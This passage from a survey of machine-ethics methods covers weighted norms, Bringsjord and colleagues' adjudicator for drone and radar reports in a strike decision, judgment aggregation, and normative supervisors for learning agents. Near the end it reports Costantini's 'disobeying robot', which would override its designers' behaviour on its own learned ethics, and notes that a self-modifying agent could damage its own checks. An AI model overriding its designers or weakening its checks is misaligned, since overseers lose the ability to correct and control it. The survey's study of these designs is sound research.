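The car does not move right. If there is no cyclist, this choice is wrong given the facts but still the best one given what the car believes.

Designers can remove this gap by writing the norms in terms of the car's beliefs. For example, a norm could require the car to move right only if it believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist. If the car's beliefs are also correct, the decision it judges best is in fact the best. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that when norms have this form, a computer can quickly translate the problem into weighted MaxSAT, the task of satisfying the most important of a list of logical conditions. Programs for solving MaxSAT already exist, but Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented the translation or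 measured how well it scales to large problems.

### The smart home with weights

The same method can be applied to the teenager's case. Suppose that the norms have the following weights, which are invented for illustration:

- Alert the police to illegal behaviour (law): 5
- Alert the parents to bad behaviour (parents): 4
- Do not alert the police once the parents know (parents): 3
- Do not report customers to the police unless the law requires it (manufacturer): 3

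| Decision | Recreational use | Medical use | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 + 4 = 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Alert only the parents | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Alert the parents and the police | 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 |

If the house's data show that the use is recreational, it calls the police, at a penalty of 3 rather than 5. The manufacturer's norm does not count against the call, because the law requires the report. If medical use remains possible, the house alerts only the parents. With these weights, the method gives the same results on whether to call the police as the argumentation framework does under the original value order and the democratic rule.

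A small change to the norms can break this agreement. Liao and colleagues' original list also contains a norm from the manufacturer to obey the law. If this norm is added with a weight of 2, alerting only the parents has a penalty of 7 in the recreational case, and the house now calls the police when the purpose is uncertain. The added norm repeats an existing concern, so the law counts twice. Under the democratic rule, repeating a value has no effect.

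### What each method asks of its designers

Designers who use weights must put the concerns of a family, a company and a legal system on a single numerical scale. Ranking legality above privacy is easier than deciding that it matters five-thirds as much. Numerical weights also give each stakeholder a reason to exaggerate its concerns. Engesser and Ciabattoni point out that weights can give specific norms priority over general ones, but that designers must choose the weights carefully when several norms interact.

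Weights can express judgements that a simple order cannot. Under the democratic rule, no number of lower values can outweigh legality, even if the offence is trivial and the harm to the family is great. With weights, several smaller concerns can together outweigh a large one. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) combines the two approaches by adding weights to a form of argumentation, and includes a working implementation in answer set programming.

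Some philosophers object to adding up different people's concerns. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) follows T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an action is permissible if it can be justified by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Its program for home agents compares individuals' objections one against another and never adds them, so two objections of strength 3 could not outweigh one of strength 5. However, the program accepts only reasons that belong to particular people. In the smart home, the legal requirement for a report would count only if a designer could restate it as somebody's interest, such as the teenager's health.

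Both versions of the council also need designers to specify which statements conflict, and the weighted method needs them to specify what the agent believes. None of these methods is designed for stakeholders who give contradictory accounts of what happened. The avatars in the 2023 version share one set of observed facts, Engesser and Ciabattoni's agent relies on its own beliefs, and Marcos-Vidal and colleagues recommend treating the facts as fixed. If the parents' own sensor had recorded no smoke, the council would have had no way to decide which device was right.

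## An adjudicator for agents that contradict each other, 2017 to 2024

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, designed an adjudicator for disputes about fact, such as a disagreement between two smoke sensors. Some of the reports it receives from several agents contradict each other, and it may have to recommend a decision before anyone can establish which are true.

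In their example, a NATO squad learns that terrorists are using an old hospital building to prepare an attack on civilians, but civilians may also be inside. The squad sends drones and a radar to check, and the devices give conflicting reports. The adjudicator has to determine whether the squad may destroy the building.

### A logic of who believes what

The adjudicator stores each report as a fact about the agent that sent it. It can be true both that the radar believes somebody is in the building and that a drone believes nobody is. If the adjudicator instead added the reports themselves to its list of facts, the list would contain a contradiction. Since a contradiction implies every sentence, the list would then support both destroying the building and sparing it.

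Storing reports this way requires a cognitive calculus, a formal logic with operators for what agents believe, know, intend and ought to do, together with fixed rules of inference. The group's larger calculi also cover perceiving, saying and desiring. To keep the example simple, Bringsjord and colleagues use a small one with two basic operators and a shorthand:

- B(a, t, φ): agent a believes φ at time t.
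- C(t, φ): φ is common knowledge at time t.
- W(a, t, φ): agent a withholds judgement on φ at time t. This is short for ¬B(a, t, φ) ∧ ¬B(a, t, ¬φ), so the agent believes neither φ nor its opposite.

Operators can be nested. B(adjudicator, 3, B(radar, 2, φ)) means that at time 3 the adjudicator believes that the radar believed φ at time 2.

Under the rules of this calculus, an agent believes whatever follows logically from its earlier beliefs. If something is common knowledge, every agent believes it, believes that the others believe it, and so on. No person believes all the consequences of their beliefs, but in *Strength Factors*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) consider this a useful way to model organisations and other agents that deliberate carefully. The rules alone define "believes", without the possible worlds that standard deontic logic relies on.

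Beliefs need their own operators because ordinary logic lets a program replace a name with any other name for the same thing. Suppose a soldier believes that the man at the desk is building a bomb, and the man is in fact the caretaker. It doesn't follow that the soldier believes the caretaker is building a bomb, but a prover that treated "believes" as an ordinary relation would draw that conclusion. ShadowProver, the group's prover described earlier, avoids this error through its use of plain symbols.

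### Double effect in five clauses

The adjudicator applies an ethical principle split into clauses. An action satisfies the principle exactly when it satisfies every clause. The other agents report on the clauses, and the adjudicator works out from their reports whether the action satisfies the principle. Designers can use any ethical theory they can write in this form. A simple utilitarian principle would need only one clause, that no available action produces more happiness.

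For the hospital, Bringsjord and colleagues use the doctrine of double effect, which two of them had already automated. Their version has five clauses:

1. The action is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its net benefit is greater than some positive amount γ.
3. The agent intends only the good effects.
4. The agent intends none of the bad effects.
5. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.

In English, clause 4 adds nothing to clause 3. The formal version by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, avoids the repetition, because there clause 3 requires the agent to intend at least one good effect. Clause 2, called the benefit clause from here on, becomes a sum:

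Σ (value of the states that the action starts − value of the states that it ends) > γ

The sum covers every time step from the action to a chosen horizon. A longer horizon can change the verdict, for example if destroying the building stops an attack next week but leaves the district without a clinic for years.

To apply clause 5, the program removes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm and checks whether the good effect still follows. If it does, the harm was a side effect. In the hospital case, the squad would still stop the attack if there were no civilians in the building, so their deaths would be a side effect. If the squad planned to kill civilians to make the terrorists surrender, removing the civilians would also remove the surrender, so their deaths would be the means.

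This test can remove too much. If the engineer who repaired the squad's missile is in the building, removing every statement about her also removes the repair, the working missile and the rescue, so the program would classify her death as the means to the rescue. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition "far from perfect" and point out that it becomes less intuitive when the two effects involve the same objects.

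They chose double effect partly because experiments had found that people's choices in moral dilemmas fit it, whatever their ethical views. These findings suggest that users would find the verdicts familiar, but they don't show that the verdicts are right. The 2017 paper also included a condition that the agent would rather not have to act. This requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left it unformalised, and the 2021 list omits it.

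Only the benefit clause is in dispute in the hospital case. Bringsjord and colleagues treat clause 1 as settled because blowing up a structure is not generally forbidden in itself. This judgment depends on how the act is described, since "destroying a building" may be allowed where "destroying a hospital with patients in it" is not. Clauses 3 and 4 concern the acting agent's intentions, and Bringsjord and colleagues assume that prior knowledge settles clause 5.

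### Four strengths of belief

The adjudicator has to combine the reports into a belief of its own, which can have one of four strengths:

1. At least one other agent believes the statement.
2. It is more reasonable to believe the statement than to withhold judgement on it.
3. It is more reasonable to believe the statement than to believe its opposite.
4. Every agent believes the statement.

Strength 2 also requires strength 1, and strength 3 also requires strength 2. Other things being equal, the adjudicator finds one attitude more reasonable than another if it believes that more agents take the first.

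The scale comes from *Strength Factors*, which adapted it from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wanted words such as "beyond reasonable doubt" because studies had found that people misunderstand raw probabilities. Their 2017 system had only one agent, so it could not count believers. It compared two statements by their probabilities when it had them. Otherwise, it compared how easily the agent could prove each statement, or how much the agent would have to change its other beliefs to accept each one.

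### The drones and the radar

The benefit clause depends on who is in the building. Terrorists and no civilians give the action a value of γ, no terrorists a value of 0, and civilians a value of −γ, whether or not terrorists are there too. (Strictly, a value of γ is not greater than γ, so the clause could never hold. Bringsjord and colleagues evidently mean it to hold in the best case.) The reports arrive as follows:

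1. At time 1, the adjudicator has the report of a high-altitude drone that detected no one. The drone's stored knowledge includes the fact that its sensors are state of the art, so it deduces that the building is empty. Destroying an empty building would have no benefit, so the adjudicator records that this drone believes the benefit clause fails.
2. At time 2, it has a report from a low-altitude drone. A bug in the drone's software, triggered by someone walking through a doorway, made it report that a person is both inside and not inside. The adjudicator records that this drone withholds judgement.
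3. At time 3, it has a report from a soldier's wall-penetrating radar, which detected two people at a desk who seemed to be assembling a weapon. The adjudicator records that the radar believes the benefit clause holds.
4. At time 4, it has a new report from the low-altitude drone, which the squad has patched and sent back. Through a window, the drone has identified the two people as civilians and the weapon as a car engine. The adjudicator records that this drone believes the benefit clause fails.

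The adjudicator now believes, with strength 3, that the benefit clause fails. Double effect requires all five clauses to hold, so the adjudicator does not approve destroying the building.

The record at time 2 does not follow from the calculus alone. Under the calculus, an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs. The low-altitude drone believes a contradiction, so it believes everything, including that the benefit clause holds and that it fails. It therefore cannot be withholding belief about the clause, which would mean believing neither. The adjudicator reaches its verdict on the faulty drone only by using background information that someone has written for it.

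### Checking the strengths

Some strengths in the published table do not follow from the published definitions. In the table below, each strength applies to the belief that the benefit clause fails. "More reasonable" means that strictly more agents take that view, and "every agent" includes those that have not yet reported.

| Time | Believe it fails | Withhold judgement | Believe it holds | Published strength | Strength by the 2021 definitions | Strength by the 2017 order |
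|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At time 2, one drone believes that the clause fails and another withholds judgement. Believing is therefore not more reasonable than withholding, so the strength should be 1. The published value at time 3 is correct on this reading. But Bringsjord and colleagues also describe their comparison as "at least as reasonable", and if ties are enough, the strength is 3 at both times.

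The most likely explanation is that two definitions were swapped. *Strength Factors* assigns strength 2 to believing rather than disbelieving, and strength 3 to believing rather than withholding. That order, with strict counting, reproduces all four published values. It also makes more sense, because someone who thinks rain is slightly more likely than not has reason to believe it will rain rather than that it won't, but may still do better to withhold judgement.

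The formula for "more reasonable" has a more serious fault, which is that it doesn't compare how many agents hold each attitude. It requires only that for every agent with one attitude there is some agent with the other, and this can be the same agent each time, so one believer is enough to match a hundred opponents. Under the formula, the belief that the clause fails has at least strength 3 at all four times. The belief that it holds also has at least strength 3 at times 3 and 4, with only the radar supporting it. The explanation in prose is clearly the intended definition, and the calculations below use it with the 2017 order.

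### What a count of believers leaves out

At time 1, a single report has the same strength as a two-to-one majority at time 4, because nobody has contradicted it yet. If the squad had used the radar first, the adjudicator would have believed with strength 3 that the benefit clause holds. A squad in a hurry might then have destroyed a building with two civilians inside. Bringsjord and colleagues set no minimum number of reports. The squad, not the adjudicator, decided to repair the drone and look again.

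The count also does not include the agents' reasons. At time 4, both drones believe that the benefit clause fails, but one bases this on an empty building and the other on two civilians inside it, and they cannot both be right. The radar and the low-altitude drone both detected people, which is good evidence that the high-altitude drone was wrong. Yet its report decides the case. Without it, only the drone that identified the engine would believe that the clause fails, and one agent would believe that it holds, so both beliefs would have strength 1.

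Agents that share a faulty sensor make the problem worse. Suppose a second agent reads the same radar as the soldier and reports the same weapon:

| Agents that rely on the radar | Believe the clause fails | Believe it holds | Strength that it fails | Strength that it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

With two such agents, the adjudicator no longer has a reason to prefer either view, and with three it believes that the benefit clause holds, although nobody has gathered new evidence. Suppose the radar mistakes an engine for a weapon in 10 per cent of scans. Two radars that err independently are both wrong only 1 per cent of the time, but two agents that rely on the same radar are both wrong 10 per cent of the time. Bringsjord and colleagues expect agents to pass on reports from other agents, so duplicates should be common. The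 adjudicator would need to record where each belief came from so that it could recognise duplicates and count each source once.

### How much of it runs

Bringsjord and colleagues state that they implemented only part of the reasoning. They gave ShadowProver four problems, one for each report, and it took between 2.87 and 3.82 seconds on each, about 13 seconds in all. Each problem covers the step from one device's findings to the adjudicator's belief about what that device believes. None covers the step of comparing the reports, where the strengths are used.

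Of the "Four Steps" described earlier, they consider the choice of ethical principle complete and the rest partly done. The scenario shows that a prover can handle statements about other agents' beliefs at this scale. Because it was a simulation with invented reports, it provides no evidence of how often the adjudicator would be right.

### Arrow's theorem

Some critics told Bringsjord and colleagues that such an adjudicator was mathematically impossible, because of the theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow. The theorem concerns methods of combining several people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. Stated for rankings without ties, it covers methods that meet four conditions:

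- The method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete and consistent ranking.
- If everyone ranks x above y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks those two.

Arrow proved that a method can meet all four conditions only if one person is a dictator, whose ranking is always the group's.

The authors reply that their agents do more than state preferences, since they send whole formulas and the arguments for them. This is a fair point, because whether there are civilians in a building is a question of fact that the agents' preferences cannot settle.

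They also reply that the theorem allows dictators, and that their adjudicator is "essentially" one, though a benevolent one that takes account of what the others report. This is mistaken, because Arrow's dictator is one of the people whose rankings go into the method, while the adjudicator is the method itself. It reaches a decision about the building only by counting the other agents' opinions. No device in the scenario determines the outcome regardless of the others, so there is no dictator by Arrow's definition.

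### Majorities that contradict themselves

A related theorem applies to judgements about facts. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, study groups that must accept or reject several logically connected statements. Their example is a committee that votes on whether emissions are above a threshold, whether emissions above it would cause global warming, and whether there will be global warming. The same thing can happen with the clauses of double effect. Suppose three agents agree on all the clauses except two:

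| Agent | The benefit is large enough | The harm is not the means | The action satisfies double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent. But the majority accepts both clauses and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

No other way of voting on each statement avoids this. Dietrich and List consider rules that work for every combination of consistent individual judgements, always produce a complete and consistent result, and decide each statement only by the individual judgements on it, in the same way for every statement. They prove that for sets of statements connected like these, every such rule either copies one individual's judgements or reverses them. With two clauses and a conclusion, reversing agent 2's judgements would produce a contradiction, so only copying is possible.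 They derive Arrow's theorem from a similar result by treating a ranking as a set of judgements such as "x is better than y". *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, a later paper (Dietrich and List, 2009), takes up the general case.

Dietrich and List emphasise that the theorems are most useful for showing which conditions to relax. For example, a designer could have the adjudicator accept a clause, or the conclusion, only if every agent accepts it. If the clauses are logically independent, the results are always consistent. This rule breaks the requirement to treat all statements alike, because one agent alone can get a clause rejected but not accepted. It is a cautious rule for deciding whether to destroy a building, but one faulty device could block every action.

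The adjudicator could also collect judgements only on the clauses and derive the conclusion itself. Bringsjord and colleagues set up the problem this way, since their agents never vote on whether the action satisfies double effect. In the table above, the adjudicator would approve an action that two of the three agents consider wrong, but it would not contradict itself.

The result then depends on how finely the designer divides the question. The benefit clause itself rests on facts about the building, and at time 4 the three devices disagree about those too. Assume that anyone inside who is not a civilian is planning an attack:

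| Device | Somebody is inside | No civilian is inside | The benefit clause holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude drone | No | Yes | No |
| Radar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repaired low-altitude drone | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The adjudicator counts opinions on the benefit clause, so the clause fails and the building is left standing. If it instead counted opinions on the facts and derived the clause from them, it would conclude that somebody is inside but no civilian is, and the squad would be allowed to destroy the building. The high-altitude drone's report of an empty building would then count as evidence against the presence of civilians that another drone has just detected at close range. Bringsjord and colleagues' scenario therefore contains the contradiction that Dietrich and List describe, and the adjudicator avoids it only because it counts opinions on the clause.

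### Whether arguments make a difference

Bringsjord and colleagues reply to Dietrich and List that each of their agents must give a valid argument, not merely call statements true or false. The adjudicator may disregard an agent's statement if another agent has a stronger argument for the opposite. This would answer their objection, because the result would no longer depend only on how many agents accept each statement. Bringsjord and colleagues say the hospital scenario is an example of this approach.

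None of the four strengths refers to an argument, so an agent with a careful proof and an agent with a guess each count as one believer. The designers criticise Dung's argumentation frameworks, the kind of graph used by the council in the smart home, because an argument there can be a bare point with no steps for a computer to check. Their method of weighing reports falls short of the same standard because it ignores those steps too. It also leaves out which argument attacks which.

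An adjudicator that did examine the arguments could reach the same verdict for better reasons:

1. The high-altitude drone infers an empty building from its failure to detect anyone. Two closer devices detected people, so the adjudicator sets this inference aside.
2. The radar infers a weapon from two people's positions and the outline of an object.
3. The low-altitude drone identifies the object as a car engine, which explains what the radar detected and undercuts the inference to a weapon.
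4. The only remaining view is that there are civilians inside, so the benefit clause fails.

This chain doesn't depend on the mistaken report that the building is empty, and extra copies of the radar's report would not affect it. But someone would have to supply rules about which observations explain which others, and how far to trust each device.

### Perception and hand-written knowledge

Another objection is that the adjudicator is applied only after perception, the hardest part, is done. Bringsjord and colleagues accept that they "took liberties" by assuming devices that can recognise a weapon or a civilian. In 2021 they considered human-level perception in robots close to science fiction, and they expected to combine their logic with other researchers' work on perception. This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves the adjudicator as dependent on accurate reports as the contract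 monitors described earlier.

People also have to write the knowledge the adjudicator reasons from, such as how a report about the building bears on the benefit clause. The designers plan to connect their programs to existing databases of general knowledge. They also suggest that automated reasoning could produce new knowledge by drawing conclusions from what an agent perceives and then reasoning from those. In the 2021 design, however, better arguments would change the verdict only if they changed which agents believe what.

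### Blocked views and weighted devices

Three years later the group revised the method in *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* (Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues, 2024). The new version uses 11 levels of likelihood, from 5 (certain) through 0 (evenly balanced) to −5 (certainly not), and assigns each belief a level according to its source. A belief based on what someone said gets level 1, "more likely than not". A belief based on perception gets level 4, "evident", because perception can be wrong. Level 5 is for mathematics. A conclusion is only as strong as its weakest premise. The program may not draw conclusions from premises that contradict each other, which addresses the problem of the drone that believed a contradiction.

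Under these rules, a good argument can outweigh a large number of believers. The paper's example is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it and offers a switch to the third. Switching wins two times out of three, but most people think it makes no difference. The argument for switching rests on what the contestant perceives and a check of every case, so it reaches level 4. The argument against switching assumes without proof that the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the prize. Its only support is that many people say so, which puts it at level 1. This is the kind of reasoning promised in the reply to Dietrich and List.

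The authors warn, however, that people often prefer bad arguments to good ones. They describe the Lying Machine, a 2010 program that used a theory of human reasoning errors to build persuasive arguments, valid or not. People found its fallacious arguments credible even next to valid rebuttals. A commander who reads an adjudicator's explanation could make the same mistake, so a computer should check the steps of the argument, though this check would not expose a false premise from a faulty sensor.

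Two of the paper's cases deal with blocked perception. In one, a robot called PERI.2 has to place nine coloured shapes on a board by reasoning from picture clues. It succeeds when it can see the clues. When the researchers hide three of them with a fog machine, it cannot prove where the piece belongs and so has no basis for acting, though stopping does no harm in a puzzle.

The other case returns to the drones and the radar, with simulated perception in a simple grid world. There are no civilians to protect and no double effect, and the adjudicator only has to estimate whether two men with an unknown device are a threat. Instead of counting believers, it uses weights that the designers have set for this situation:

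likelihood = the largest of ¼ × high-altitude drone, ¼ × radar and ½ × low-altitude drone

The estimates develop as follows:

| Time | New information | Likelihood of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The high-altitude drone detects only the building | 0 |
| 1 | A dust storm blocks the low-altitude drone's view | 0 |
| 2 | The radar detects two men at a suspicious device (level 4) | ¼ × 4 = 1 |
| 3 | The low-altitude drone identifies a car engine (level 4 for no threat) | −(½ × 4) = −2 |

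This removes several weaknesses of the 2021 version. The high-altitude drone no longer treats detecting nobody as evidence that the building is empty. A device with a blocked view leaves the estimate unchanged, whereas the faulty drone of 2021 weakened another drone's report. The closer look prevails because it has greater weight, without support from a mistaken report. Adding a second reading from the same radar with the same weight would not change the largest number, so duplicates could not change the result. The disadvantage is that ten independent radars would count for no more than one.

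The published rule still does not settle time 3 by itself. If each device's level for "there is no threat" is the reverse of its level for "there is a threat", the rule gives contradictory results from the same reports. For "there is no threat", it gives the largest of 0, −1 and 2, which is 2, so a threat has a likelihood of −2 and is unlikely. For "there is a threat", it gives the largest of 0, 1 and −2, which is 1, so a threat is more likely than not. Bringsjord and colleagues explain that the low-altitude drone's camera should override the radar, and their program reports −2, but a designer would have to add that priority to the rule.

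## Logical supervisors for agents that learn, 2021 to 2026

Designers wrote every rule that the adjudicator applied to the drones and the radar, and they could change any of them. An agent that learns from rewards contains no such rules. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number as a reward after each one, and gradually finds out which actions bring the most reward in which situations. Q-learning, a common version, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step, it corrects the estimate:

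Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

r is the latest reward, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The number α sets the size of each correction, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

These estimates show which action the agent prefers, but they don't contain a rule that anyone could read or correct. Designers who want such an agent to obey a norm can either keep the norm outside the agent and use it to remove forbidden actions, or use it to set the rewards during training.

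### Removing forbidden moves

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021) took the first approach with an agent that plays the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man collects food pellets in a maze and loses if it meets a ghost. After it eats a power pellet, the ghosts become scared and it can eat them for 200 points each. A "vegan" Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, a norm that conflicts with the aim of scoring points.

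The supervisor receives the list of possible moves before the agent chooses one, whereas Arkin's governor checked an attack that the controller had already proposed. Suppose Pac-Man is at (2, 3) and a scared ghost is just north of it, at (2, 4):

1. A translator turns the game state into facts: the two positions, and that the ghost is scared.
2. Rules of the "counts as" kind connect these facts to the norm. A move counts as eating a scared ghost if it would leave Pac-Man within one square of the ghost, since the ghost moves too.
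3. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives what is forbidden. It uses a defeasible deontic logic, in which a duty holds if some rule supports it and every rule for the opposite either does not apply or loses to a stronger rule. Here Pac-Man must not move north, and must not stop where it is.
4. The supervisor removes these two moves, and the agent takes whichever remaining move has the highest Q-value.
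5. If no permitted move is left, the supervisor gives each move a score, which is the number of norms it complies with minus the number it violates. The agent chooses among the moves with the highest score.

The score in step 5 weights all norms equally, so one grave violation would score better than two trivial ones. This made no difference in vegan Pac-Man, which had only one norm.

Neufeld and colleagues ran six tests of 100 games each. The "safe" agent had learned to avoid all ghosts, and the "hungry" agent had learned to eat scared ghosts. The "vegetarian" rules forbid eating the blue ghost but no other ghost.

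| Agent and rules | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, no supervisor | 88% | 1,189 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Hungry, no supervisor | 87% | 1,504 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Safe, vegan | 89% | 1,193 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hungry, vegan | 92% | 1,212 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hungry, vegetarian | 94% | 1,414 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Hungry, vegetarian with "danger" rule | 87% | 1,336 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

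The hungry agent scored about 292 fewer points a game under the vegan rule. This was less than the roughly 340 points a game it had been earning from ghosts, so the supervisor did not make it worse at the rest of the game.

The safe agent still ate about three ghosts in 100 games under the vegan rule. Sometimes Pac-Man is trapped between two scared ghosts and has no permitted move. Pac-Man can also reach a power pellet and a ghost at the same moment. The ghost is not yet scared when the supervisor checks the move, so the rule does not apply.

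The supervisor saves a report of each violation. Neufeld and colleagues used these reports to identify four places in the maze where vegetarian Pac-Man might be unable to comply. Without retraining the agent, they added a rule that keeps it away from those places when a ghost is near. With the new rule it ate no blue ghosts, but it had eaten only about one in 100 games under the old rules, so the test is weak evidence of an improvement. The average score fell by 78 points.

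Designers can also replace the prover. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes a version of the supervisor written in answer set programming and compares it with the original over 1,000 games.

### Judges that set the rewards

Chaput and colleagues took the second approach in 2021, with judging agents adapted from the ETHICAA project. Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2023) give a fuller account in *Apprentissage de comportements éthiques multi-valeurs par combinaison d’agents juges symboliques*. They simulate a small electricity grid in which each building has a learning agent that manages its energy. At every step, the agent decides how much energy to consume from the grid, consume from its battery, store, give away, buy and sell.

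Four judges, each with its own rules, represent four moral values:

- Comfort: it is moral to improve the comfort of the building's occupants.
- Affordability: it is immoral to spend too much of the user's budget.
- Inclusion: it is moral to make comfort more equal across buildings.
- Sustainability: it is moral to limit exchanges with the national grid.

Energy is usually scarce in the simulation, so the values conflict. A household that takes all it needs leaves less for the others. If it takes less, it is less comfortable, and if it buys from the national grid, it acts against sustainability and perhaps affordability.

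Each judge rates each of the six amounts as moral, immoral or neutral. Its reward is:

number of moral ratings ÷ (number of moral ratings + number of immoral ratings)

If all six ratings are neutral, the reward is 0.5. The system settles conflicts between the four judges by giving the learner the average of their rewards.

Averaging hides those clashes from the learner. Suppose the comfort judge gives three moral ratings and one immoral one (0.75), the sustainability judge gives the reverse (0.25), and the other two judges are neutral. The learner receives 0.5, the same as if all four judges were neutral. The ratings can also be crude. Under one sustainability rule, any gift of energy is moral, so a gift of one watt earns the same rating as a gift of a thousand.

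Chaput and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times for 10,000 steps, with 26 buildings in the smaller version and 100 in the larger. With all four judges active from the start, the average reward rose for most of the run and then fell near the end, mainly because the agents did badly on inclusion. Chaput and colleagues could not tell whether the learning algorithm or the inclusion rules caused this.

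In another scenario, the judges joined one at a time during the run. The agents adapted to the sustainability judge after it joined and did slightly better on inclusion than when all the judges were present from the start. Sustainability improved less than when it was the only value. Chaput and colleagues also removed judges one at a time and report that the agents could adapt to this too.

Chaput and colleagues recognise that a simple average is too limited. If a hospital is desperately short of power, comfort should outweigh the objection to buying energy, but in other situations sustainability should come first. Fixed weights could not easily express this, so the researchers suggest that the judges could argue with each other or that a further judge could combine their ratings.

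### An overseer that learns its rules

In both of these designs, people write the rules and the overseen agent learns. In *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021), the overseer learns instead. The system monitors people or chatbots that answer customers' questions online. Companies have codes of ethics for this work, but a code that uses a word like "honesty" does not specify which answers are dishonest.

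In their example, a customer asks about the features of a product and receives the answer "ProductX is environmentally friendly":

1. One agent extracts the answer from the chat, and another translates it into a logical statement.
2. An evaluation agent finds that the statement is on its list of sensitive slogans. It has no information that the slogan is relevant to this product.
3. It applies a rule it has learned: unethical(V) ← sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V).
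4. It concludes that the answer is unethical, and a monitoring agent notifies whoever gave it.

If someone later records that the slogan is relevant, the evaluation agent withdraws its verdict. The rule therefore treats every sensitive slogan as irrelevant until someone records otherwise, so an incomplete database would cause many false alarms.

If the evaluation agent has no rule for a case, a human expert labels the answer ethical or unethical. The program then uses inductive logic programming, which searches for a general rule that gives the right results on labelled examples when combined with stored facts. People can read and correct the resulting rule, unlike a table of Q-values.

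Dyoub and colleagues tested the prototype on "a very small set of examples" and reported no accuracy figures. Their translator could handle only simple sentences, and they had too few labelled cases. The system only sends alerts, but they think it could also act as a governor, stopping an answer before the customer receives it.

### Agents that check themselves

An agent that keeps learning may develop goals or plans that nobody examined before its release. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, therefore proposes that agents built on logic should interrupt their work from time to time to check their own behaviour. A check can have four parts. For a robot that hands out medicine, they might be:

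1. Events that trigger the check: the robot has given a patient a dose.
2. A property that must hold during some period: it gives no second dose within four hours.
3. Later events that would make the property irrelevant: a doctor changes the prescription.
4. A repair if the property fails: the robot calls a nurse and stops handing out medicine.

A repair can also change the agent itself, for example by replacing a faulty software component. Costantini allows for a "disobeying robot", which could refuse to do something its designers built in if doing it in the current situation would break an ethical rule the robot had learned.

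Costantini checks only the properties a designer has selected, to avoid slowing the agent down. Someone still has to foresee what might go wrong, and Costantini cites the view that specifying what to monitor is the main obstacle to such checks. An agent that can replace parts of its own software could also damage the checks, unless its designers protect them.

### The Pinocchio pipeline

Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, presented at the University of Luxembourg in March 2026, combines several of these ideas in a design called π-NoCCHIO. The design takes its avatars from the Jiminy council and its judges from AJAR, an earlier framework in which each judge weighs arguments for and against an action's morality. Its agent, which learns to predict violations separately from rewards, comes from later work by Neufeld.

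Training works as follows:

1. The agent acts, and a program turns the resulting state into facts.
2. For each norm, the stakeholders' avatars put forward arguments about whether the norm applies. One graph forbids stopping on the road, exempts taxis, and cancels the exemption if there is a parking space nearby.
3. If the agent has not complied with a norm, and the norm survives the arguments, the agent receives a violation signal of −1.
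4. The agent updates two estimates, one of future reward and one of future violations.

The agent first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then takes the one with the highest expected reward. In Alcaraz's example, a taxi in a city is trying to pick up a customer, with a parking space nearby and a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. The last two columns below, added here for comparison, show the totals if the designer instead subtracted an invented penalty for each violation.

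| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations | Total with a penalty of 20 | Total with a penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 | 80 | 50 |
| Drive at 30 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Drive at 50 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Drive at 70 | 80 | 1 | 60 | 30 |

The π-NoCCHIO taxi drives at 50 to the parking space. With a penalty of 20, it would stop on the road. A penalty of 50 would prevent this, unless delay lost the taxi twice as many points. Driving at 50 would then earn only 20 points, while stopping on the road would earn 50 after the penalty. Alcaraz keeps violations separate from rewards mainly because no fixed penalty is certain to be large enough if rewards have no upper limit.

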